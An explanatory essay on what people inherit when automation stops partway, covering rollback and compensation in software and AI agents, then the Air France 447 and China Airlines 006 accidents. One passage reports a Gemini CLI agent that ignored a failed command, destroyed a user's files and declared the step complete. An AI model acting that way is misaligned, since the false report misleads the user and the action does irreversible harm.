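# When automation hands back a half-finished task: what the human inherits and what can still be undone

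## What a human takes over when a task is half done

Much automated work runs in steps, and each step changes something: a control surface moves, a database record takes a new value, money leaves an account. The *handback* is the moment when the automation stops before the last step and a person has to take over. It can come from a fault, as when the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, or it can happen because a person presses stop or the program reaches a decision it isn't authorized to make.

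The person who takes over receives an *inherited state*, which is the condition of the aircraft, the system or the outside world at the handback, including everything the automation has already changed. If only some of the steps have taken effect, the person has inherited a *partial execution*.

AI agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and run actions through software tools, often hand work back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a request and the next stop) and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches.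 Claude sorted the reasons into categories, so the shares are rough. Most of these stops probably left nothing worse than a half-edited file, but taking over is harder when the completed steps have changed something outside the file.

### A state that nobody designed

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes the standard way databases avoid leaving work half done. They group actions into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or has no effect. If a transfer between two accounts fails after the debit, the database undoes the debit, and no other program can read the intermediate balance.

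The guarantee that an unfinished transaction will be undone covers only changes inside the database. Gray's example was a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. Each booking is a completed transaction with a separate company, so the agent cannot simply abort it. If the work stops after the flights are booked, the traveller has flights but no car or hotel.

Designers of cloud software often accept temporary inconsistency on purpose. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for such software, warns that the overall view of a system may be inconsistent while the steps of an operation run and should become consistent again when they all finish. If the operation stops partway, the inconsistency remains.

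A system can fail partway through a change even if it works before and after. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show they are running, and that close the connection if a signal is late. If an engineer changes the interval to ten seconds, each version works on its own, but during the update servers still running the old version disconnect those running the new one. One of Amazon's test environments missed a fault in an update because all its servers changed over at once, so the two versions never ran side by side.

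In a simpler case, an agent must move 1,000 customers to a new price plan. For each customer, it has to update a record, send an email about the new price and charge a card. It works in batches, so the updates run ahead of the emails and the emails run ahead of the charges. It stops after updating records 1–600, emailing customers 1–400 and charging customers 1–250.

That leaves four groups. The first 250 customers are complete. The next 150 have been emailed about the new price but not moved to it. Another 200 are on the new plan but haven't been told, and the last 400 are untouched. No manager approved moving 200 people to a new price without telling them, yet the next billing run will use their records as they stand. Most of this happened because the agent worked in batches. If it had finished each customer before starting the next, a stop would have left at most one customer partly processed.

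### What has happened and what the human knows about it

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers. The *epistemic state* is the context and information the agent works from, and the *world state* is what its actions have changed in the outside world. The epistemic state is only data, so a program can always restore it to an earlier point, but the world state can be only partly reversed. A person who takes over the task faces the same division, and also has to rely on the agent's own account for much of what they know.

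That account can be badly wrong. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, a blog post about repairing agents' mistakes, retells what happened when a user asked the Gemini CLI agent to move his files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the directory failed. The agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files, one at a time, to a place that did not exist, which deleted them. It then listed the old directory, found it empty and declared that stage complete. An empty directory is exactly what success would have looked like too. When the user asked the agent to revert the move, it had a detailed history of files in a folder that had never existed. (The user has since deleted his post, so the story rests on Vanlightly's summary and quotations.)

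An agent's history of tool calls can also describe effects that no longer exist, because its environment has gone back to an earlier point. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' state, has to handle this case. Operators of ordinary software have a similar problem in AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, where a person who cannot see whether a service has restarted does not know whether a change still needs to be undone or already has been.

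In the price-plan example, suppose the agent's last log entry shows 240 charges, but the card processor has made 250. Someone who trusts the log and resumes at customer 241 charges ten people twice. Gray wanted users to see the log of completed steps so they would know what was done and what remained to do or undo. His last resort, for a step that no program could undo, was to send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". That message hands the task back to a person, and its usefulness depends largely on the log that comes with it.

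### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

A *reversible action* is one that somebody can undo, restoring the earlier state. Ticking a box on a form is reversible until you submit the form. A *compensable action* has an effect that nobody can erase but that a second action, the *compensating action*, can offset. For example, a shop that charges a card by mistake can refund the money, though both entries stay on the statement. An *irreversible action* is one that nothing available can undo or adequately offset, such as deleting the only copy of a photograph.

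Researchers disagree about how to classify some ordinary actions, such as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Anthropic also used an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The disagreement mostly disappears when the email's content is considered. A second email can correct a wrong price, but it cannot make a stranger forget someone's medical history. Both are *external effects*, changes in a system or person outside the owner's control, but only the wrong price is compensable. Payments vary in the same way, since a merchant can refund a card charge but cannot offset a transfer to someone who keeps the money.

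Whether unfinished work can be recovered depends as much on the circumstances as on its content. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into an unsaved box on a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. They set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting has authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime.

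A reversible action can become irreversible over time. For example, a *soft delete* hides data at once but erases it only after a set delay. Once the delay runs out, the data can be restored only from a backup. The *recovery window* is the time in which someone can still undo an effect.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls through its public interface were irreversible, again using Claude to classify them. But Anthropic sampled individual calls, so the estimate doesn't show how many tasks include at least one irreversible action.

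### Going back and going forward

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state by reversing or compensating the completed steps. To *roll forward* is to finish or repair the remaining ones. For the 1,000 customers the work looks like this:

| Customers | Number | Already in effect | Work to go forward | Work to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 250 | Record, email, charge | None | 250 record reversals, 250 correction emails, 250 refunds |
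| 251–400 | 150 | Record, email | 150 charges | 150 record reversals, 150 correction emails |
| 401–600 | 200 | Record | 200 emails, 200 charges | 200 record reversals |
| 601–1,000 | 400 | Nothing | 400 updates, 400 emails, 400 charges | None |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,250 of 3,000 actions** | **400 updates, 600 emails, 750 charges** | **600 record reversals, 400 correction emails, 250 refunds** |

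Rolling back takes 1,250 actions and finishing the task takes 1,750, but rolling back fully restores only the 200 customers for whom nothing but a record had changed. Nobody can recall the 400 emails, and the customers who received them end up with two contradictory messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate graphical programs, in which the undo dialog marks what it cannot reverse so that users do not fall for an "illusion of complete reversibility".

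Rollback can also destroy other people's work. In tests on small files, Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit, then a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved original. The later edit was lost in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit when the two were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. The files were synthetic and the edits came one after another, so the tests show that this loss can happen but not how often. In the price plan example, if a customer corrects her address after the agent's update, restoring her whole old record will also restore the old address, so the repair should change only the price.

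Rolling back can fail when the old version cannot use what the new one has produced. AWS describes an update that starts compressing data before saving it. Once the new version has saved any data, the old version cannot read it, so rolling back breaks the service. A rollback may also undo only some of the changes. *Planarian* gives the example of an agent that reverts a report on its own disk but leaves its changes to a remote database in place. Compensating actions can fail too. Microsoft advises making each one *idempotent*, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once, so that a person or program can safely try again.

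AI agents often have no way to return to an earlier state. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and described rollback as the rarest capability in that literature.

Rolling forward avoids all this but has its own risks. If the agent stopped because the new price was wrong, 750 more charges make things worse. Even if the price was right, whoever continues has to know which steps are already complete. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again pays the invoice twice, and one that declares success leaves the customer without a receipt. The successor in the paper is another model, but a human could make either mistake just as easily. Models do repeat completed steps. In *OptionWorld*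 (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, 33 runs produced 106 attempts to redo an operation after the system had accepted it as complete. The benchmark rejected the repeats, but a card processor without such a check might have charged the card again.

In some tasks, a person can no longer choose between finishing and undoing the work after a certain point. The saga pattern, which builds long tasks from steps with compensating actions, allows for such a point of no return, called a *pivot*. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* requires the remaining steps to finish once the pivot succeeds. Microsoft's other guide therefore recommends placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks.

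The person can finish the task for some customers and undo it for others. For the price plan, the person could charge the 150 customers who already have the email and reverse the 200 changed records whose customers haven't been told, which takes 350 actions. Customers 1–400 are then on the new plan, the other 600 are on the old one, and no account is half changed. When a traveller has three flights but no hotel room, Microsoft similarly advises offering another hotel before cancelling the flights, and letting the customer decide. Whether a company can have two prices for a while is a business decision that can't be made from a log.

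### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a cockpit, a trading system and a deleted database.

1. **What state did the human inherit?** For the price plan, the answer is the four groups of customers, including the 200 with a new price and no email.
2. **What did the human know about it?** A person with the agent's log may have 240 charges in mind when there are 250, and may not know why the agent stopped.
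3. **How long was the recovery window?** The 200 unannounced price changes are easy to reverse until the next billing run uses them. Deciding takes up part of the window. In AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, an operator weighs a full rollback against a repair, and part of the network stays unreachable the whole time.
4. **What did the first corrective action do?** It often comes when the person knows least, and it changes the state that everyone afterwards has to work with. Restarting the agent from customer 1 could charge 250 people a second time. Pausing the billing run takes a moment, is reversible, and leaves time to compare the log with the card processor's records.

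## Air France 447: what the crew inherited when the autopilot disconnected

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. At 2:10:05 UTC the next morning, the autopilot of the Airbus A330 disconnected at 35,000 feet above the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, at 2:14:28, and nobody survived. Search teams needed almost two years to find the wreckage and the flight recorders. Most of what is known about those minutes comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

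The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the disconnection, leaving two copilots. The one in the right-hand seat, aged 32 with 2,936 hours, was the *pilot flying*, who handles the controls. The one in the left-hand seat, aged 37 with 6,547 hours, was the *pilot not flying*, who monitors the flight and reads out messages. According to Learmount (2012), then operations and safety editor at Flightglobal, the captain implied that the pilot flying was in charge but never spelled out who should do what.

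### Speed, angle of attack and protection against a stall

An aircraft's computers calculate its airspeed by comparing two pressures. A *pitot probe*, a tube that points into the oncoming air, measures total pressure, and sensors on the fuselage measure static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air alone. At Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound, total pressure is about one and a half times static pressure. If ice crystals block the tube, the pressure inside drops towards the static value and the computers calculate a speed that is far too low.

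In the BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet, if icing of the airspeed probes lowers the calculated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3, the pilots see 97 knots instead of 272. They also see an altitude about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure. Electric heaters keep the probes clear in ordinary conditions but can't always keep up with dense ice crystals. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two. The A330 has three probes feeding three independent speed calculations, which protects it well if one probe fails but poorly if all three ice up in the same cloud.

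The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the top of the wing and lift falls. This is a *stall*, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The A330's pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack. They had a marker on the speed scale, which disappears when the flight control computers reject the speed data, and a stall warning, in which a voice repeats "stall" followed by a cricket sound.

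In an A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules that Airbus calls *control laws*. In *normal law*, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. *Alternate law* replaces normal law when the speed data fail the computers' checks. It removes that limit and leaves only the stall warning. In the version that applied on flight 447, sideways stick movements also drove the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) directly, instead of commanding a rate of roll as in normal law.

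### The inherited state at 2:10:05

The calculated speeds from the copilot's and captain's probes fell within about a second of each other. With two of the three speeds gone, the autopilot disconnected and alternate law took over. The third speed fell about two seconds later, and the *autothrust*, which sets engine power automatically, also disconnected. The engines then stay at their current power until a pilot moves the levers or presses a button. The crew had just decided to slow from Mach 0.82 to about 0.8, so the locked power may have been low. In its study of similar events, the BEA warned that if pilots leave the power locked, it may not suit the angle of the nose.

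The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The standby instrument was wrong for about a minute. The flight recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, the one in front of the pilot flying, and investigators could reconstruct it only in part.

The aircraft was flying with thin margins before anything failed. The BEA calculated that the flight computer's recommended maximum level was between 37,200 and 37,600 feet, because the air was warmer than the crew had expected. Both copilots had been discussing this limit for some time. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the stall warning, which corresponds to about 40 knots of speed. A fairly gentle pull on the stick can use up that margin.

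Much of the aircraft still worked. Both engines ran normally and the control surfaces responded to the stick. The pilots' displays of nose angle and bank were still correct because they use inertial sensors, which don't depend on the pitot probes. Weight and balance were within limits, and turbulence was light. The autopilot had not been masking a growing imbalance, as the one on China Airlines flight 006 had in 1985.

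The BEA also simulated what would have happened if the pilot flying had left the stick alone. A sideways gust had tipped the aircraft just as the autopilot disconnected, and in the simulation it kept rolling gradually, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. The crew therefore needed to level the wings but did not need to correct the altitude.

It is harder to establish what the crew knew. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying said that they had lost the speeds, then mentioned alternate law and the protections. He had named the two most important changes. But the procedure for unreliable airspeed depends on a pilot recognising the situation and recalling the first steps from memory. Those steps are meant to keep the aircraft in a safe range by flying a set nose angle and power, with the automatic systems off, until the crew can look up exact values in a table.

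Air France had split the Airbus procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, for when the speed problem dangerously affected the flight, and a longer procedure for when it did not. A crew that judged the flight safe and went straight to the longer procedure would find no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. The screen that lists faults had room for seven lines, and a crew had to deal with and clear the first messages before any others appeared. The pilot not flying read the messages out in a disorganised way, and neither pilot began the procedure for the speed problem.

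### Forty-six seconds to the stall warning

The pilot flying announced that he had the controls and pulled the stick back and to the left. Moving it left made sense because the aircraft was rolling right. Learmount attributes the backward pull to a small loss of indicated altitude, about 90 metres, which is almost exactly the false drop that the BEA calculated for an iced probe. If Learmount is right, the pilot was first reacting to a measuring error, and his reaction made the aircraft climb towards a ceiling that the pilots had been discussing minutes earlier.

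He then moved the stick from side to side, nearly to its stops, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded for about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. It should have continued until about 2:10:15 and started again at 2:10:17. It probably didn't because its threshold depends on the Mach number, and once all three probes iced up, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack.

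An aircraft loses speed as it gains height in a climb like this. An A330 at that altitude and Mach 0.8 moves through the air at about 460 knots (the displayed speed is much lower because the air is thin). If the engines only just balance the drag, the speed after a climb of height *h* is √(*v*² − 2*gh*), where *v* is the starting speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A climb of 2,500 feet therefore reduces the speed by about 65 knots. When the left-hand display recovered at 2:10:36, it showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than at the disconnection. Descending again would recover most of the speed lost in the climb, so up to this point the pilot's action was still reversible.

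The pilot not flying saw the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying did push the stick forward, and the aircraft climbed more slowly. The crew came closest to recovering the aircraft at 2:10:49, when the nose was pitched up a little over 6 degrees, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

At the same moment, one of the displays was guiding him upwards. The *flight director* is a pair of crossbars that show a pilot which way to steer to follow a chosen path. The bars disappear when the computers lack two valid speeds and return automatically when two are available again, unless someone has switched the function off. Before the disconnection, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their altitude. When they reappeared at 2:10:26, the mode had changed to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 2:10:42 it was a climb of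 1,400 feet per minute. The recordings show where the bars were and how the stick moved, but not where the pilot was looking, so nobody knows how far he followed the bars. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, which prevents the bars from returning with guidance like this.

At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet and still climbing, the stall warning began to sound continuously.

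### How recovery became harder

The crew responded to the warning with full power and more nose-up stick. The computers adjust the movable horizontal surface on the tail to suit the pilot's inputs, and over about a minute they moved it from 3 degrees nose-up to 13, where it stayed until impact. A few seconds of pulling on the stick had been easy to reverse, but the effect was harder to undo once the tail surface had moved to match.

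| Time | Altitude | Angle of attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | About 2.5° | Autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:49 | About 37,500 ft | Just under 5° | Roll under control, nose back down to about 6° |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | About 6° | Continuous stall warning begins |
| 2:10:57 | 37,500–38,000 ft | About 10° | Shaking probably strong enough to deter a test pilot from pulling further |
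| Shortly after 2:11:06 | About 38,000 ft | 16° | Highest point of the climb |
| About 2:11:45 | About 35,000 ft | Above 40° | Falling at about 10,000 ft per minute, stall warning stops |
| 2:13:32 | Approaching 10,000 ft | Above 35° | Pilot flying calls out the altitude |

For about the first 45 seconds, recovery needed only small corrections. Even when the continuous warning began, a pilot could probably have recovered by lowering the nose a few degrees and accepting a descent, as other crews did, because the aircraft had plenty of height to convert back into speed.

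There is less evidence on whether Flight 447 could have recovered from an angle of attack of 10 degrees, but a crew in the same model of aircraft had recovered from about that angle. In November 2003 an A330-200 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost at least two of its pitot probes to ice at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick all the way back. The stall warning sounded several times and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. The crew answered each warning by pushing the nose down hard, and over four minutes the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The comparison is limited because the BEA doesn't give that aircraft's weight or speed, and its crew reacted to each warning immediately.

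Past that point nobody can calculate the answer with confidence. The BEA's simulation of the aircraft's movements is valid only within the range that flight tests have covered, so investigators had to stop it at 2:10:54, three seconds into the continuous warning. Learmount thinks the crew could still have recovered more than a minute later, in the full stall, if they had recognised the stall and applied the recovery procedure. This is one expert's opinion. It is consistent with the BEA's list of causes, which mentions the lack of "any actions that would have made recovery possible", but neither includes an estimate of how much height the manoeuvre would have used.

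Learmount reports that the pilots didn't recognise the stall because they took the shaking and the loud rush of air for signs that they were flying too fast, when the aircraft was stalling at low speed. The BEA found that pilots regard overspeed as a serious danger, partly because their theory courses present the high-speed stall as equal to the ordinary one, and partly because exceeding the limit sets off an insistent alarm. On a modern wing, though, drag rises so steeply that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to pass the speeds at which test pilots have shown it to be safe. The speed-trend arrow may have added to the confusion. As a frozen probe cleared, the measured speed jumped, so the arrow indicated acceleration at around the time the stall warning began, even though the aircraft was slowing down.

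At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying said "controls to the left" and took over, using the button that gives one stick priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately without saying so. So for most of the minute before the captain returned, the pilot who suspected the climb was wrong was not the one holding the stick.

### The captain's return

The pilot not flying started calling the captain at 2:10:50, and the captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. This was a second handover, and he inherited a very different situation from the one the copilots had received 97 seconds earlier. The plane was back at about 35,000 feet, where it had been when the autopilot disconnected, so the altitude alone would have looked normal. But the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its engines near full power, and rolling as far as 40 degrees to the right.

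The stall warning, the clearest clue to what was wrong, sounded for 54 seconds and stopped about three seconds after the captain entered the cockpit. The computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Without valid readings, there is no warning. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but on this flight the stall was too deep for the warning to operate.

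It also meant that the warning could come back when a pilot did the right thing. Soon after 2:12:15 the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by that sound would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. But the warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA linked two of those restarts to a nose-up input.

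At 2:12:02 the pilot flying told the captain that he had no more displays, and the pilot not flying said that they had no valid indications. The captain would not have learned from either remark that the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet, lost its speed and stalled. The nose angle would not have made this obvious either, because the nose was pointing up. According to the last recorded values, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, about 108 knots, and moving forward over the sea at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at an angle of about 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring the wind, the air was meeting the wing at about 61 degrees.

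On paper, the captain was the best prepared of the three. The report's training records list only one stall exercise at a named cruising altitude, 33,000 feet, which he did while converting to an older Airbus around 1990. When he returned to the cockpit, impact was 166 seconds away. The copilots stayed in both pilots' seats, so he had no controls of his own, and he had to work out what had happened from what he could see. Even with a correct diagnosis, he would have had to communicate it to the pilot holding the stick. At about 2:13:47, with the aircraft well below 10,000 feet, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls.

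### How other crews coped

The BEA studied 13 other cases, from five airlines, in which A330 and A340 crews had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which an aircraft can safely fly. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every crew eventually got it back. Alternate law lasted to the end of the flight in 12 cases. The longest continuous loss of valid speed was three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left-hand display of flight 447.

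These crews mostly did very little. They kept the nose where it had been in cruise, or they descended to gain some margin. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, one of them of 3,500 feet, altitude varied by about 1,000 feet. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and only one of those warnings resulted from a distinct movement of the controls. The rest came from flying in turbulence at cruising speed in alternate law, where the margin is small.

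No crew applied the official procedure, and the investigators found no sign of its memory items in the recordings or the crews' accounts. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Flight directors stayed on throughout, as they did on flight 447, and in two cases the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Statements from 17 events, two of which were also among the 13, describe similar behaviour. Crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely turned to the procedure. They noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with everything else.

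So the handback was survivable, and these crews survived it without following the procedure that Airbus and the airlines had written for it. But 13 cases are limited evidence. Even if one crew in five lost control in such events, 13 good outcomes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The BEA could also study only events for which it had recordings and crew reports, so the sample was unlikely to include a disaster. It left out the TAM flight, the one that most resembled flight 447, because it had no crew report.

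### Causes, training and blame

The BEA's summary describes the accident as a succession of six events. First, the measured speeds disagreed, probably because of ice, and this disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to alternate law. The other five events concern the crew. The pilot flying destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure. The pilot not flying noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little. The crew then failed to identify the approaching stall and didn't react at once. Finally, they never diagnosed the stall itself.

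It would be a mistake to read that as a verdict of pilot error, partly because the BEA, the French investigation agency, does not assign blame. It also set up a human factors group to ask whether another crew would have done the same. The group argued that people act on their mental picture of a situation, and that a rare failure needs signs clear enough to change that picture quickly. Studies it cited suggest that under heavy workload people favour what they see over what they hear, and may disregard an alarm that contradicts their instruments. On this view, expecting pilots to notice 54 seconds of stall warning is less reasonable than it seems to someone outside the cockpit.

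According to Learmount, training was the BEA's first priority for the European regulator. The 41 recommendations also covered simulators, relief of the captain and cockpit design. On cockpit design, the investigators analysed the fault-message screen, the flight directors and the stall warning, all of which had made it harder for the crew to understand the state of the aircraft they had taken over. All three pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but that one session had not prepared them well enough.

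Opinions differ on what additional training should include. The European regulator's study found that manual flying skills decline without practice, which favours more hand flying. Some airlines also taught recovery from extreme attitudes. Learmount points to an American Airlines crash in 2001, in which a copilot who had hastily learned such techniques used the rudder so violently in rough air that the fin broke off. He describes a general consensus that pilots should concentrate on staying in control, though others want recovery training as well. Flight 447 supports the emphasis on staying in control, because its crew had about 45 seconds in which ordinary flying would have been enough, and after that they needed a manoeuvre outside the range anyone could simulate.

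In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. The judges did not rule out pilot errors but said that nothing could be held against the pilots.

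The main question is whether it was reasonable to rely on pilots to handle this failure. Learmount explains that regulators certify an aircraft on the assumption that its pilots have certain basic skills, so the pilots are in effect part of the design. Airbus can point to 13 crews who kept control. The victims' families can reply that none of the 13 followed the required procedure and that many pilots distrusted the stall warning. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) adds that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. I find the families' reply stronger on foreseeability than on causation, since the same evidence shows that most crews kept control.

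Air France has said it will appeal the ruling. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such matters, to review the legal questions.

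## China Airlines 006 and Tesla Autopilot: handovers with little or no margin left

Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, who took over an aircraft close to balanced flight, the captain of China Airlines flight 006 took over one that had already banked 64 degrees to the right. After he switched off the autopilot of his Boeing 747SP on 19 February 1985, the aircraft fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have had even less chance to recover. In 2022 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that in a group of 16 crashes Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, on average.

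### How the autopilot hid the imbalance

Flight 006 was carrying 251 passengers and 23 crew from Taipei to Los Angeles, cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The autopilot was steering, and a linked system adjusted engine power to hold a displayed speed of about 254 knots. US accident investigators reconstructed the flight from its data recorder in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

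Shortly after 10:10 a.m. Pacific time, the wind made the plane's speed fluctuate, and the system reduced power and then added it again. Three engines responded. The fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power. According to the NTSB's analysis, it stopped burning fuel about 90 seconds later, but the Board's list of findings, reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, says instead that it remained stuck at low power throughout. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight.

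When an aircraft has more thrust on the left than on the right, its nose swings to the right and it starts to roll that way. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, the surface on the tail fin that turns the nose. This autopilot couldn't move the rudder. It could only use the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, and only as far as a pilot would move them by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees. So it held its course by keeping the aircraft banked slightly to the left.

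This worked less and less well as the aircraft lost speed. Flying slightly sideways added drag, and at 41,000 feet the aircraft was already 4,000 feet above the altitude at which it could cruise efficiently on three engines. The force from a control surface varies roughly with the square of the displayed speed, so the drop from 251 knots to 225 reduced the force from the wing surfaces by about 20% at any given angle. The three working engines were still pushing as hard as before, so the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to get the same result.

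| Time | Displayed speed | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 250 knots | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 knots | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | About 235 knots (interpolated) | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 232 knots (interpolated) | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 225 knots | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 knots | About 20° left, then released | 64° right |

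At 10:13:58 the autopilot had been at its limit for 15 seconds, and the aircraft was rolling from a left bank into a right one. Its wings were level at that moment, which would normally reassure a pilot.

The autopilot was correcting the roll but not the uneven thrust that caused it. The captain's attitude display, which shows bank and nose angle, looked normal for most of this time, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling speed, the only sign of trouble was the control wheel, which kept turning further to the left. The captain wasn't holding it, and pilots don't usually check it when they scan their instruments. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to turn the wheel himself and would probably have noticed how much correction the aircraft needed.

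### What the captain took over

The NTSB concluded that the captain was fully aware of the engine problem and was then watching the airspeed almost exclusively. At about 10:14:30 he released the autopilot from its altitude hold to lower the nose and gain speed. The aircraft was banked about 20 degrees by then. Speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds.

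He therefore received the whole imbalance at once, along with the bank that had built up since the autopilot reached its limit. The bank had taken 35 seconds to grow from zero to 23 degrees and only 17 more to reach 64.

Boeing's training manual described how to avoid this. After an engine failure with the autopilot on, the pilot should add thrust and adjust the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred before disconnecting. The rudder is then making almost all of the correction that the autopilot would otherwise make unnoticed. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training on the 747, but had never experienced one in the air. The recorder shows no rudder correction from him before he lost control.

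The captain's next inputs probably made things worse. Ten seconds after he disconnected the autopilot, the wheel was 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way, and seven seconds later it was 57 degrees to the left. He saw the horizon line on his attitude display turn vertical and didn't believe it. The first officer's display and the standby display showed the same thing, but the first officer also thought the displays had failed. The NTSB found no sign of a fault and concluded that the pilots had become disoriented. The flight engineer believed the other three engines had stopped, but the NTSB concluded that they ran throughout, at or near idle.

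The aircraft entered cloud, leaving the pilots with no outside view. It lost 10,310 feet in the first 33 seconds, with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon, and rolled through a full circle. The crew pulled hard enough to produce about five times the force of gravity. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, where the captain could see the horizon and use it to level off. He did so at about 9,500 feet, some two minutes and 20 seconds after the disconnection. The crew had enough height to recover from the 31,500-foot fall only because it began at 41,000 feet.

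The crew then misjudged the state of the aircraft a second time. They told air traffic control "Condition normal now" and began climbing to continue to Los Angeles. They could regain the lost altitude, but they could not repair the tail in flight. The dive had torn 10 to 11 feet off the left side of the horizontal tail, including a control surface, and a similar section off the right. It had also bent the wingtips up by two to three inches and broken the locks that hold the landing gear up. During the climb, the flight engineer noticed that some of the landing gear was down and that one hydraulic system was empty. The captain diverted to San Francisco and landed safely.

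Nobody died, but the NTSB classified two injuries as serious: a crew member's strained back and a passenger's broken foot. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that 15 passengers and two cabin attendants needed emergency treatment.

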